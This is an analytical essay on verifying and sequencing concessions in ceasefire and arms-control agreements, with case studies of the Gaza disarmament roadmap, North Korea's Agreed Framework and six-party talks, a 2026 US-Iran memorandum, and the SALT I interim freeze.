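Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. She used hazard analysis, which estimates how each feature of a case changes the risk that fighting will resume at a given moment, if it has not already resumed. Stronger agreements lasted longer, and demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all appeared to help. States might sign strong agreements only when peace is likely anyway, but stronger agreements still lasted longer after Fortna controlled for factors such as how decisively the war had ended, how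 deadly it had been and whether the two states had fought before.

*Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (Mattes and Savun, 2010) examines negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 2005. It focuses on provisions that reduce uncertainty about each side's military strength, such as third-party monitoring and a requirement to submit military information for outside verification. The more of these provisions a settlement contained, the lower the risk that the war would resume. This evidence is closer to the work of a disarmament certifier than Fortna's. However, the sample is small, and parties that intend to fight again may refuse to reveal such information, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are. Neither study tests whether monitors still help when the side that has to act rejects their findings.

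### Gaza's terms

In Gaza, mediators have made Israeli withdrawal and large-scale reconstruction depend on verified disarmament. President Trump presented a 20-point plan in September 2025, and a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the territory, took effect on 10 October. The Security Council endorsed the plan in November. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), Israeli forces would withdraw in line with milestones linked to demilitarisation, but could keep a security perimeter until Gaza was safe from any renewed terrorist threat. The parties still had to agree on the milestones. The resolution also authorised two new bodies until the end of 2027: an International Stabilization Force, and the Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee the transition.

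The plan's promise about Palestinian statehood was weaker. It said that conditions might exist for a credible path to self-determination if the Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, carried out reforms and the rebuilding of Gaza advanced. The plan assigned nobody to certify that those conditions had been met. In the Council's debate, Guyana's delegate objected to making the Authority's role depend on preconditions that cannot be measured.

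More detailed rules followed on 30 July 2026, when Hamas and other Palestinian factions accepted a 15-point roadmap from the Board. An earlier version, which i24NEWS's *Board of Peace Gaza chief published roadmap for Gaza peace plan* summarises, explained that every stage needed independent verification because trust between Israelis and Palestinians was "effectively nonexistent". The final text, in The National's *Read Gaza Board of Peace's Hamas disarmament plan in full* (2026), sets out this sequence:

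1. All parties approve the roadmap, and a timetable follows within 14 days unless the certifier extends the period.
2. Israel and Hamas complete their outstanding commitments under the ceasefire, including an end to military operations.
3. The National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, a group of Palestinian technocrats, enters the territory, and the stabilization force deploys.
4. The factions hand over heavy weapons, depots, production sites and tunnels to the committee in stages, while Israel withdraws in stages.
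5. At the end, only the committee holds or controls weapons in Gaza.

An International Verification Committee certifies each stage before the next begins. Its members represent the Board, the stabilization force and the states that guarantee the deal. Neither Israel nor Hamas has a seat, but the committee is not fully independent, because the Board negotiated the roadmap and the force will help carry it out. The text contains no inventory of weapons and no rule for what happens if the members disagree.

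As in Northern Ireland, the negotiators tried to avoid the appearance of surrender, so the factions would not have to give any weapons to Israel or any other non-Palestinian body. A source at the Board told Eichner and Halabi (2026), in *Gaza deal explained*, that the weapons would be stored outside Hamas's reach and disabled there under the force's supervision. Hamas would also disclose the locations of its tunnels and workshops, and the force would carry out inspections. But the stored weapons would remain usable until someone disabled them, and Israeli critics fear that Hamas could intimidate the committee that holds them.

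### What has happened since July 2026

The parties soon disagreed about whether Israel had to withdraw during disarmament or only afterward. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's representative for Gaza, said that withdrawal must move "in lockstep with decommissioning" (JNS's *Board of Peace, Mladenov hail ‘historic’ agreement on Hamas disarmament* (2026)). Days later the Board said that Israeli forces would stay on the Yellow Line, the ceasefire boundary inside Gaza, until decommissioning was complete (Al Bawaba's *Gaza weapons disarmament must come before Israeli withdrawal, peace board says* (2026)). The roadmap links the two processes but leaves their timing to a later timetable, so Hamas could have accepted it believing that each batch of weapons would bring a partial withdrawal.

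Even the Board's stricter reading did not satisfy Israel, and Prime Minister Netanyahu rejected the roadmap on 9 August. In JNS's *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump’s Board of Peace*, the Israeli researcher Kobi Michael argues that the roadmap contradicts Trump's original plan by separating light from heavy weapons and leaving them in Gaza under Palestinian control. The Board replied that disarmament could not be orderly or verifiable until other institutions were in place, and that letting those institutions in would not require Israel to give up territory.

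Israel's refusal affected certification because the roadmap's 14-day period starts only when all parties have approved it. The Palestinian committee and the stabilization force also need Israeli permission to enter, and Palestinian police recruits need it to leave for training in Egypt. Israel, which must eventually act on the certifier's finding, can therefore prevent the process that would produce it. Israeli officials could answer that Hamas can also prevent it by keeping its weapons.

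Each side gave the other grounds for suspicion. In late November, Mladenov told the Security Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments and was still striking every day, while Hamas had not ended all its military activity. Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* quotes his warning that neither side could use the other's delay as "license for its own inaction". The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas reclaiming weaponry despite disarmament agreement, IDF says* reports the Israeli military's accusation that Hamas was recovering weapons despite the agreement. Israel's defence minister said on 1 December that his forces held 70 per cent of Gaza, whereas the military put the share under the ceasefire at about 54 per cent. He added that if Hamas was ever disarmed, the Israeli army would most likely be the one to do it (JNS's *IDF slays Hamas terrorist who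 took part in Oct. 7 massacre* (2026)).

The Board has tried to win Israel's acceptance by offering it more say. Berman's *BoP official* quotes a Board official promising that Israel will have "a very strong input" in certifying demilitarisation, and that neither withdrawal nor reconstruction will begin until demilitarisation is complete. This may make a finding more credible to Israel, but it gives Hamas reason to doubt that the certifier would ever report success. Iraq developed the same doubt about the Security Council. Most of the $17 billion that donors have pledged depends on verified progress, so any delay also harms Palestinian civilians.

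Mladenov also put pressure on Israel, writing to Netanyahu that the Board could abandon its role in Gaza if Israel did not meet its obligations (Weiss, 2026, *Board of Peace threatens to withdraw from Gaza unless Netanyahu follows roadmap*). On 29 November the Israeli security cabinet approved a limited deployment of the stabilization force. Four days later the force's commander, the American general Jasper Jeffers, announced that up to 500 personnel would go to Rafah, an area under Israeli control, within 60 days, but he gave no date for disarmament. Israel's foreign ministry said the personnel's only mission was to disarm Hamas. *Trump-backed peacekeeping force to deploy up to 500 personnel in Gaza* (Daily Sabah) points out that the Security Council gave them a broader mandate.

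The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* argues that the deployment will probably not change much, because the troops will not fight Hamas for its weapons and Hamas can still choose whether to hand them over. Hamas says it is committed to the roadmap, but its leader Khalil al-Hayya also promised that week to continue its armed struggle. A certifier could test those statements only once the handover had begun. In early December 2026 Israel was still keeping the Palestinian committee out of Gaza, so nobody in the territory could accept Hamas's weapons under the roadmap.

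## The order of concessions with North Korea and Iran

Much of the quarrel over Gaza is about whether Israel has to start withdrawing before Hamas has finished disarming. Each side has a reason to let the other begin, because whoever acts first has to rely on the other to follow. How much it risks depends on how soon it would notice that the other side had stopped complying, and on how long it would need to undo its own step:

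exposure = loss per month × (months to notice + months to undo)

Suppose Arvia loses 5 for each month without rocket engines, and Belmar loses 10 for each month of lighter pressure on Arvia. If Belmar stops the food trains, Arvia notices the same day and needs a month to restart its sealed production line, so its exposure is 5 × (0 + 1) = 5. If Arvia secretly restarts the line, the inspectors notice within two weeks and Belmar can stop the trains at once, so Belmar's exposure is the same, 10 × (0.5 + 0) = 5. But if Arvia scraps its machines and needs two years to replace them, its exposure rises to 5 × (0 + 24) = 120. To match that, Belmar would have to give something it couldn't take back either, such as a large cash payment.

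A government can revoke a sanctions waiver or cancel a fuel shipment in a day, although it can't recover fuel the other side has already burnt. The other side may need months to restart a sealed reactor and years to rebuild a dismantled one. It can never take back information. Once inspectors know how much plutonium it has made, it loses whatever it gained from their uncertainty.

Negotiators usually begin with steps that both sides can undo. This makes it easier to start, but also easier to leave.

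The best statistical evidence on the order of concessions comes from civil wars. *Sequencing the Peace* (Joshi, Melander and Quinn, 2017) used yearly data on how far the parties to 34 comprehensive peace agreements, concluded between 1989 and 2012, had carried out each provision. The first election after an agreement tended to strengthen the peace if the parties had already carried out several measures to accommodate former opponents, such as an amnesty or a share in government. Otherwise, the election tended to be followed by renewed fighting.

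An election is hard to reverse and gives the winner power over the loser, so the result fits the argument that a side needs some protection before it takes such a step. But the evidence covers only 34 agreements, and parties that already want peace are probably quicker to accommodate each other, which would make the order look more important than it is. Rival states also have no common election to prepare for. The evidence on order between them comes from a few agreements, and the most instructive are those the United States concluded with North Korea and Iran.

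### The Agreed Framework of 1994

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples and found signs of several separations between 1989 and 1991. They could date them because one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, removes the americium and so resets the clock. After t years, the share of plutonium-241 that has decayed is

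1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

This is about 5 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after three. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, and the CIA thought the country might have enough for one or two bombs.

The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal that June after talks with the United States. A year later it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that made the reactor's history much harder to reconstruct. The rods held another 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for about five bombs.

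American negotiators decided that stopping North Korea from extracting this plutonium was more urgent than finding out what it had done before 1992. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, North Korea would first freeze its programme, later let the IAEA account for all its nuclear material, and only then dismantle its plants. The table combines the signed text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), with what the two sides agreed privately and what happened in practice.

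| Step | Who gives | When | How it is checked | How fast it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the small reactor, fuel plant and reprocessing plant; stop building two larger reactors | North Korea | Within a month of signing | IAEA inspectors, seals and cameras | About two months for the small reactor |
| Store the 8,000 fuel rods in sealed cans | North Korea, with American technicians | Mostly 1996 to 2000 | IAEA seals | Days to open the cans, about six months to extract the plutonium |
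| Deliver fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | United States, through a consortium | From January 1995 | Shipping records, meters at power plants | At once for future shipments, never for burnt oil |
| Build two power reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each | The consortium | Target date 2003 | Both sides can see the site | Work can stop any day |
| Account fully for past plutonium | North Korea | When much of the reactor project is complete, but before key nuclear parts arrive | IAEA measurements, records and waste samples | Never |
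| Deliver the key nuclear parts | The consortium | After the accounting | Both sides can see the site | Hard to recover, though the reactors need imported fuel |
| Ship the fuel rods abroad | North Korea | Starting when the key parts arrive | IAEA count | Never, in practice |
| Dismantle the old plants | North Korea | Complete when both new reactors are | IAEA inspection | Years |

The United States set up the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, with South Korea and Japan. The new reactors were of a type that is harder to use for making bomb material and runs on fuel North Korea would have had to import.

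The early steps were easy to undo. North Korea kept its reactor, its reprocessing plant and its plutonium, while the United States risked little more than a few months' oil. The steps that neither side could undo came late and in a deliberate order. North Korea would not have to account for its past nuclear activity until the consortium had built much of the first new reactor, and the consortium would not deliver the parts needed to run it until it had that account. The reactor buildings served as a kind of deposit. The consortium could not recover the money it had spent on them, but they gave North Korea no electricity until it completed the account.

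President Clinton's promise of the reactors was weaker than it looked. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), he promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange their financing and construction. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would try to supply reactors from the United States, subject to approval by Congress. The Agreed Framework was an executive agreement, so the Senate never ratified it. The month after the signing, Clinton's party lost control of both houses of Congress, and the new majority disliked paying for the oil.

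The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. The small reactor could produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the freeze kept North Korea from making nearly 50 kg there. The two larger reactors would have made far more. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, saw one of them in January 2004 and found it badly deteriorated. North Korea never finished either. Both sides had treated the freeze as reversible, but it became partly permanent because the larger reactors decayed without maintenance.

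### The collapse of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew they were secretly trying to enrich uranium. The American delegation said the officials admitted it. North Korea later denied having admitted it and said it had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons.

Both sides undid their early steps within three months. On 14 November the consortium decided to stop oil deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea announced it would restart the reactor, and ten days later it was removing seals and disabling cameras. The inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reactor was running again by the end of February. By its own account, North Korea had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods by mid-2003.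 It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The American explanation is that North Korea cheated. The Agreed Framework did not mention uranium enrichment, but it committed North Korea to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment plants. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. American intelligence was less certain about the scale of the effort. In 2007 officials had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire enrichment technology, but only moderate confidence that it was still trying. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which settled part of the argument, although it could have built much of the plant after 2002.

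North Korea says the United States did not deliver what it had promised. The reactors were due in 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the first reactor was unlikely to be ready before 2008. Fuel oil often arrived late because Congress was slow to release the money. Washington had promised to start reducing trade barriers within three months, yet it kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. It had also promised formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons, but in January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". North Korea caused some of the delay itself. It long objected to a South Korean reactor design, and work stalled for months after one of its submarines landed commandos in South Korea in 1996.

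Both accounts are largely true. North Korea seems to have begun dealing with Khan in the late 1990s, so the Bush administration's hostility cannot have been the cause, but the reactors were already far behind schedule by then. The order of concessions made both failures harder to deal with. Inspectors would have noticed a restart at Yongbyon within days, but they had no right to look for centrifuges elsewhere until the full accounting, which depended on progress with the reactors. Late construction therefore postponed the inspections most likely to uncover cheating. North Korea's only remedy for the delay was to break the freeze.

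The American response remains controversial. The consortium stopped the oil because of an enrichment programme that was probably years from producing any weapon-grade uranium. This gave North Korea an occasion to end a verified freeze on enough plutonium for about five bombs. Supporters of the decision replied that continuing the deliveries would have rewarded cheating. That is a fair objection, but the United States had no smaller penalty that would have left the freeze in place.

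### Action for action in 2007 and 2008

China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea for the next round of talks. In September 2005 the six governments agreed that North Korea would abandon its nuclear weapons, and that they would all proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". North Korea would receive each delivery of oil in return for a particular step, instead of receiving oil every year in return for a freeze of indefinite length.

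Under the first exchange, agreed in February 2007, North Korea had 60 days to shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It missed the deadline because it first wanted to recover about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen after American pressure. North Korea received the money in June, and the IAEA confirmed the shutdown in July.

In October the six governments agreed on a second phase. By the end of the year, North Korea would disable its three main plants and hand over "a complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes. The others would supply the equivalent of another 950,000 tonnes of oil, and the United States would begin removing North Korea from its list of states that sponsor terrorism. Disabling the plants was meant to be harder to undo than freezing them. American technicians helped to remove equipment and unload fuel, and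 American officials expected North Korea to need about a year to reverse the work. The earlier shutdown would have taken two months to undo, by the measure of exposure used above.

North Korea matched its pace to the oil deliveries, unloading fewer fuel rods a day when they fell behind. In June 2008, almost six months late, it delivered its declaration, which reportedly listed about 38 kg of separated plutonium. The next day it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The declaration left out uranium enrichment, and some American estimates of the plutonium were as high as 50 kg, a difference that would be enough for two bombs.

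Inspectors needed samples to decide between such figures. Nuclear waste contains traces that show how much fuel a plant has reprocessed and when. The reactor's graphite core provides an independent check. Neutrons change the proportions of certain isotopes in the graphite's impurities, such as boron, so a few small pieces can show the core's neutron exposure over the reactor's lifetime. Physicists can then calculate the total plutonium the reactor has made without relying on its operating records.

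The United States wanted North Korea's written acceptance of sampling before taking the country off the terrorism list. The October agreement had not made this a condition of removal. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said publicly in June that Washington had brought verification forward from the third phase into the second. The United States had a good reason, because a declaration that nobody can check is worth little. But North Korea had already carried out much of its second phase when Washington changed the terms, and it regarded the new demand as a breach.

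In July the six governments agreed that verification would include site visits, documents and interviews with technicians, and that any other measures would need unanimous agreement. The United States could have removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism as early as 11 August, but did not. North Korea then stopped disabling its plants, and in September it had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant. The American envoy, Christopher Hill, flew to Pyongyang and returned with what Washington described as an understanding that covered sampling at declared sites. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the list.

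A month later North Korea denied having agreed to any sampling. Talks in Beijing in December ended without a written protocol, and Washington said that oil deliveries could not continue without one. By then North Korea had received about three quarters of the oil. In April 2009 it launched a long-range rocket. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the talks. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

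The United States had thus given up its main remaining concession in return for an oral promise whose content the two sides disputed. It could legally have put North Korea back on the terrorism list, but this required a new finding, and Washington did not do so until 2017. Disablement was partly effective. North Korea did not restart the reactor until 2013, but in 2009 it needed only months to reprocess the fuel rods it had unloaded as part of disablement.

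### What the memorandum of June 2026 gave at once

The most recent American attempt to put off the nuclear questions followed a war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. On 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. According to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), they signed it digitally. The 14 paragraphs, which Deccan Herald's *The 14-point draft of the US-Iran deal* prints in full, divide the issues as follows:

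| Issue | From signing | Left to talks lasting up to 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Both countries and their allies stop, including in Lebanon | The final deal confirms this |
| Shipping | The United States starts lifting its blockade and ends it within 30 days; Iran uses its "best efforts" for safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Nothing, though Iran is to discuss the strait's future administration with Oman |
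| Oil | The United States waives sanctions on Iranian exports | Nothing |
| Frozen funds | The United States promises to release them | The procedure for release |
| Other sanctions | No new ones | A schedule for ending all of them |
| Enriched uranium | Iran keeps its nuclear programme as it is | How to dispose of the stock, at least by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision |
| Enrichment | The same standstill | What Iran may do in future |

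The two governments could extend the 60 days by agreement. Talks on the final deal were to begin once the parties had started to carry out the paragraphs on fighting, the blockade, shipping, oil and frozen funds. The talks would cover only the remaining paragraphs. Before they began, both countries had to stop fighting and let ships through, and the United States also had to allow oil sales and begin work on releasing Iran's money. These conditions included no nuclear step by Iran.

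The memorandum left the permanent end of sanctions for the final deal, but the oil waivers were due at signing and were to last until sanctions ended, whether or not Iran diluted any uranium. Washington exchanged the waivers, which mattered most to Iran in the short run, for the reopening of the strait, and held back the larger reward. Vice President Vance, quoted in The New Indian Express, said of the Iranians that "as they do more, they receive more", and a senior official quoted in ABP Live's *Inside US-Iran Deal* compared economic relief to a dial that would respond to Iran's behaviour. These descriptions fit the permanent end of sanctions but not the oil waivers.

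This may have been a reasonable choice, since the closed strait was hurting the world economy and the nuclear issue could not be settled quickly. The 2015 agreement had taken more than 18 months to negotiate. Senator Roger Marshall, also in The New Indian Express, defended the short period, saying that Iran uses talks to gain time.

The nuclear standstill, however, could not be verified. On 5 June, 12 days before the signing, Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the IAEA had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, was for 13 June 2025, and the agency could no longer determine the stock's size, composition or location.

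With the formula and assumptions used earlier for Iran's breakout time, about 41 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would yield the 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium needed for one bomb. Producing it this way would take about 110 SWU, roughly 2 per cent of the work needed to produce it from natural uranium. One bomb would use about 9 per cent of the stock, so the whole stock would be enough for ten. If Iran had moved a tenth of the stock during the 60 days, nobody outside Iran would have had a count that could show it was missing.

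No verified nuclear measure was in place when the 60-day period began, whereas the freeze of January 2014 began with inspectors at the plants and a measured stock. The memorandum provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance but left its members, powers and starting date open, and it set no date for the return of IAEA inspectors. The 60 days could therefore pass without producing any evidence to inform the decision the two governments had deferred.

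### Who broke it

The memorandum failed over shipping before its nuclear terms mattered. Iran told ships to use a route along its own coast and declared a stretch of Omani waters a restricted zone. In early July, three tankers near Oman were attacked. The United States struck more than 80 targets in response on 7 July, and the Treasury revoked the oil waiver that evening. Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt 'cancer'* reports that the waiver should have run until 21 August. Iran then fired on American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait.

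On 8 July reporters at a NATO summit in Ankara asked Trump whether the memorandum was over. "To me, I think it's over," he replied, according to Reuters' *Donald Trump tells NATO deal with Iran is 'over'* (2026).

The United States said that Iran had broken its promise of safe passage by attacking commercial ships, and that the strikes were meant to prevent further attacks. Iran said that the ships had ignored warnings and that the United States was interfering with Iran's arrangements for the strait. Iran's foreign ministry said that the strikes and the loss of the oil licence had made parts of the truce "ineffective".

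In the memorandum, Iran had undertaken to "make arrangements" for safe passage, which it read as authority to choose the route. The United States read the same paragraph as a duty to let ships through. The American reading is more convincing, because firing on a tanker is hard to reconcile with best efforts for its safe passage. But both governments had also promised to refrain from force, and the paragraph on oil waivers contained no exception for a dispute over shipping. The memorandum did not say who would decide which breach came first or what response was proportionate.

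The concessions in force were also unusually easy to withdraw. Iran could threaten ships within hours, and the United States could bring back oil sanctions with a single announcement. Neither side had yet received a benefit it would regret losing permanently. In mid-July, after further strikes, Trump reimposed the blockade of Iranian ports. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated After Biggest Deal Blows Up in His Face* reports that he was now playing down the agreement as "just an MOU".

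The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an agreement. Boxerman's *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* describes the deadline's passing as largely symbolic by then. He reports that analysts had thought the vague terms favoured Iran, and that no American strikes had become public since late July. Economic pressure had replaced strikes, with Iran restricting the strait and the United States restricting Iran's ports.

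A verified nuclear freeze might not have prevented the truce from collapsing, because the two governments' dispute was over ships. But it would have given both a nuclear reason to repair the truce. Without a freeze, the United States lost no inspections and Iran lost no agreed nuclear rights when the truce collapsed.

### Inspectors still shut out

The two governments held no further talks for months. In September the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and two American envoys exchanged messages through mediators in New York, according to CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026).

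By 2 November Iran was offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met its demands. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran mulls 2-day Hormuz plan amid last-ditch talks* quotes Iran's spokesman as saying that "only then can we discuss the subsequent stages". Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* describes one Iranian version of the plan, which lists seven American steps for the first day, including lifting the blockade and sanctions, withdrawing forces from the region, releasing frozen assets and paying compensation. Iran would reopen the strait on the second day, under its own rules.

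Under the plan, the United States would find its concessions harder to reverse than Iran would. It could not recover compensation or released funds, and would need weeks to bring its forces back, while Iran could close the strait again in an afternoon. Iran can reply that the United States has twice abandoned an agreement, in 2018 and in July 2026, and that waivers proved worthless to it after three weeks.

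A similar dispute about who goes first has kept the IAEA out. In November Iran told the agency that inspections could not be discussed while the American president was threatening Iranian nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran promised to resume its full obligations when conditions allowed. Iran also asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or misuse information from inspections, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is unusually severe here, because a report on where the uranium is would also show an attacker where to strike.

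The United States, Britain, France and Germany want Iran to give inspectors access first. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspection (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

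Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The other governments therefore cannot rule out that Iran is building a bomb, although the agency's lack of knowledge is not evidence that it is.

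The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures", which could break the deadlock if each side made a small concession. Inspectors might, for example, visit one damaged site in return for a pledge not to attack it. Neither government has moved in that direction. Trump said in November that the United States was "just keeping it the status quo", and Secretary of State Rubio said economic pain had made military action unnecessary. Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي* reports that Trump warned later that month that any new strike would certainly hit a mountain site in Iran, although he added that the United States had seen no real activity there. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reports that Araghchi said on 29 November that there had been no new developments in the talks and that Iran's two-day plan was still on offer.

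## Deadlines and what happens when they pass

The American memorandum with Iran had already collapsed by the time its 60 days ran out in August 2026, so little depended on the date. A deadline matters more when the interim measure is still working, because the parties then need to know whether it goes on. Arvia and Belmar have until 1 December to decide about the engine factory and the railway. They could choose any of these defaults:

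| Default | What happens on 2 December if they have not decided | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | All obligations end; Arvia may restart its production line and Belmar may stop the food trains, but neither has to | The 1972 freeze on missile launchers |
| Continuation | The machines stay sealed and the food trains keep running | The UN administration of Kosovo |
| Reversal | The seals come off and the railway closes again automatically | The snapback rule in the 2015 Iran agreement |
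| Decision by a third party | An arbitrator rules on the factory and the railway, and the ruling binds both governments | The Bosnian town of Brčko |

The choice of what happens after the deadline affects which government is in a hurry to settle. Suppose the best settlement on offer is worth 50 to each. If the freeze would continue and is worth 55 to Belmar, Belmar will let the deadline pass, even if Arvia is left with only 20. If everything would lapse and leave Belmar with 30, it has a reason to settle in time. If an arbitrator would decide and is equally likely to give Belmar 70 or 30, Belmar can expect 50 on average, so it will prefer the settlement if it dislikes risk. But arbitration can also discourage compromise, because if both governments expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each has a reason to keep its position extreme.

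### How common end dates are

Koremenos tested her theory of time limits on a random sample of treaties about economics, the environment, human rights and security, which she later enlarged to 234 agreements. Fixed terms are common in these agreements, and much more common than escape clauses, which let a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions.

She found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term when they were more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less likely when renegotiation would be costly. A fixed term is useful when a change may last, such as the growth of a rival coffee producer, because the parties can rewrite the bargain when it expires. An escape clause is better suited to a temporary shock, such as one bad harvest. Human rights treaties seldom expire, since their purpose is to bind later governments too.

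These data help explain why negotiators include end dates, but they do not show whether negotiators meet them. An end date also does not always mean that a decision has been deferred. Many investment treaties run for ten years and then renew automatically unless a party gives notice.

### The five-year missile freeze

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The Soviets wanted to limit defences against ballistic missiles and leave offensive weapons for later, but the Americans would not accept limits on defences alone. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments broke the deadlock in May 1971. They agreed to negotiate a permanent treaty on missile defences, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, together with a temporary and partial limit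 on offensive missiles. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both on 26 May 1972.

The temporary part, called the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
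| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could go above its starting number of submarine launchers only by scrapping older launchers. Each side verified the other's compliance from outside, mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with that monitoring or hide weapons from it. The Soviet Union got higher limits partly because the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile, which the agreement did not restrict.

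The Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. It had no provision for talks that ran past five years, so by default it would lapse. The United States tried to discourage failure by linking the talks to the ABM Treaty. The National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* includes a statement made on 9 May 1972 by the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith. He said that if the two countries did not reach a more complete agreement within five years, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the treaty.

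Smith was threatening to give up the agreement that the Soviet Union had wanted most. But his statement was unilateral, so it did not commit the Soviet Union to anything, and it gave the United States a reason to withdraw without obliging it to. Smith made similar statements on other points the negotiators could not settle. One gave an American definition of a "heavy" missile, after the Soviet delegation had refused to agree on a definition. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with much larger ones that the agreed text did not clearly forbid.

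### How multiple warheads undid much of the freeze

The freeze restricted the Soviet Union. According to FAS, it had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, a rate that would have added another 1,000 by 1977. The United States had not added any missile launchers since 1967 and was instead fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. The Minuteman III, on alert from 1970, carried up to three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which entered service in 1971, carried up to ten.

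White House briefing notes from May 1972, transcribed on a private site as *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), present the omission of MIRVs as an advantage because the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes and leave American ones alone. The notes also argue that critics should compare the agreement with what would happen without one, not with an ideal agreement.

Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimated the forces of both countries year by year. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine missiles gives these totals:

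| | End of 1972 | End of 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | none |
| Warheads on American missiles | 4,028 | 6,976 | +73 per cent |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,050 | about 2,400 | +17 per cent |
| Warheads on Soviet missiles | 2,005 | 3,674 | +83 per cent |

The average number of warheads per American launcher rose from 2.4 to 4.1, while the number of launchers stayed the same. The increase in Soviet launchers came entirely from submarines. With bomber weapons included, Norris and Cochran's totals rise from 7,873 to 10,810 for the United States and from 2,573 to 4,242 for the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's public figures, which also include bombers, are lower but still show substantial growth during the freeze, from 5,700 to 8,400 for the United States and from 2,500 to 3,300 for the Soviet Union.

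The Soviet Union installed most of its multiple warheads later. In 1972 it had 1,547 land-based missiles with one warhead each, by Norris and Cochran's count. In 1979 it had fewer land-based missiles, 1,398, but they carried 4,186 warheads.

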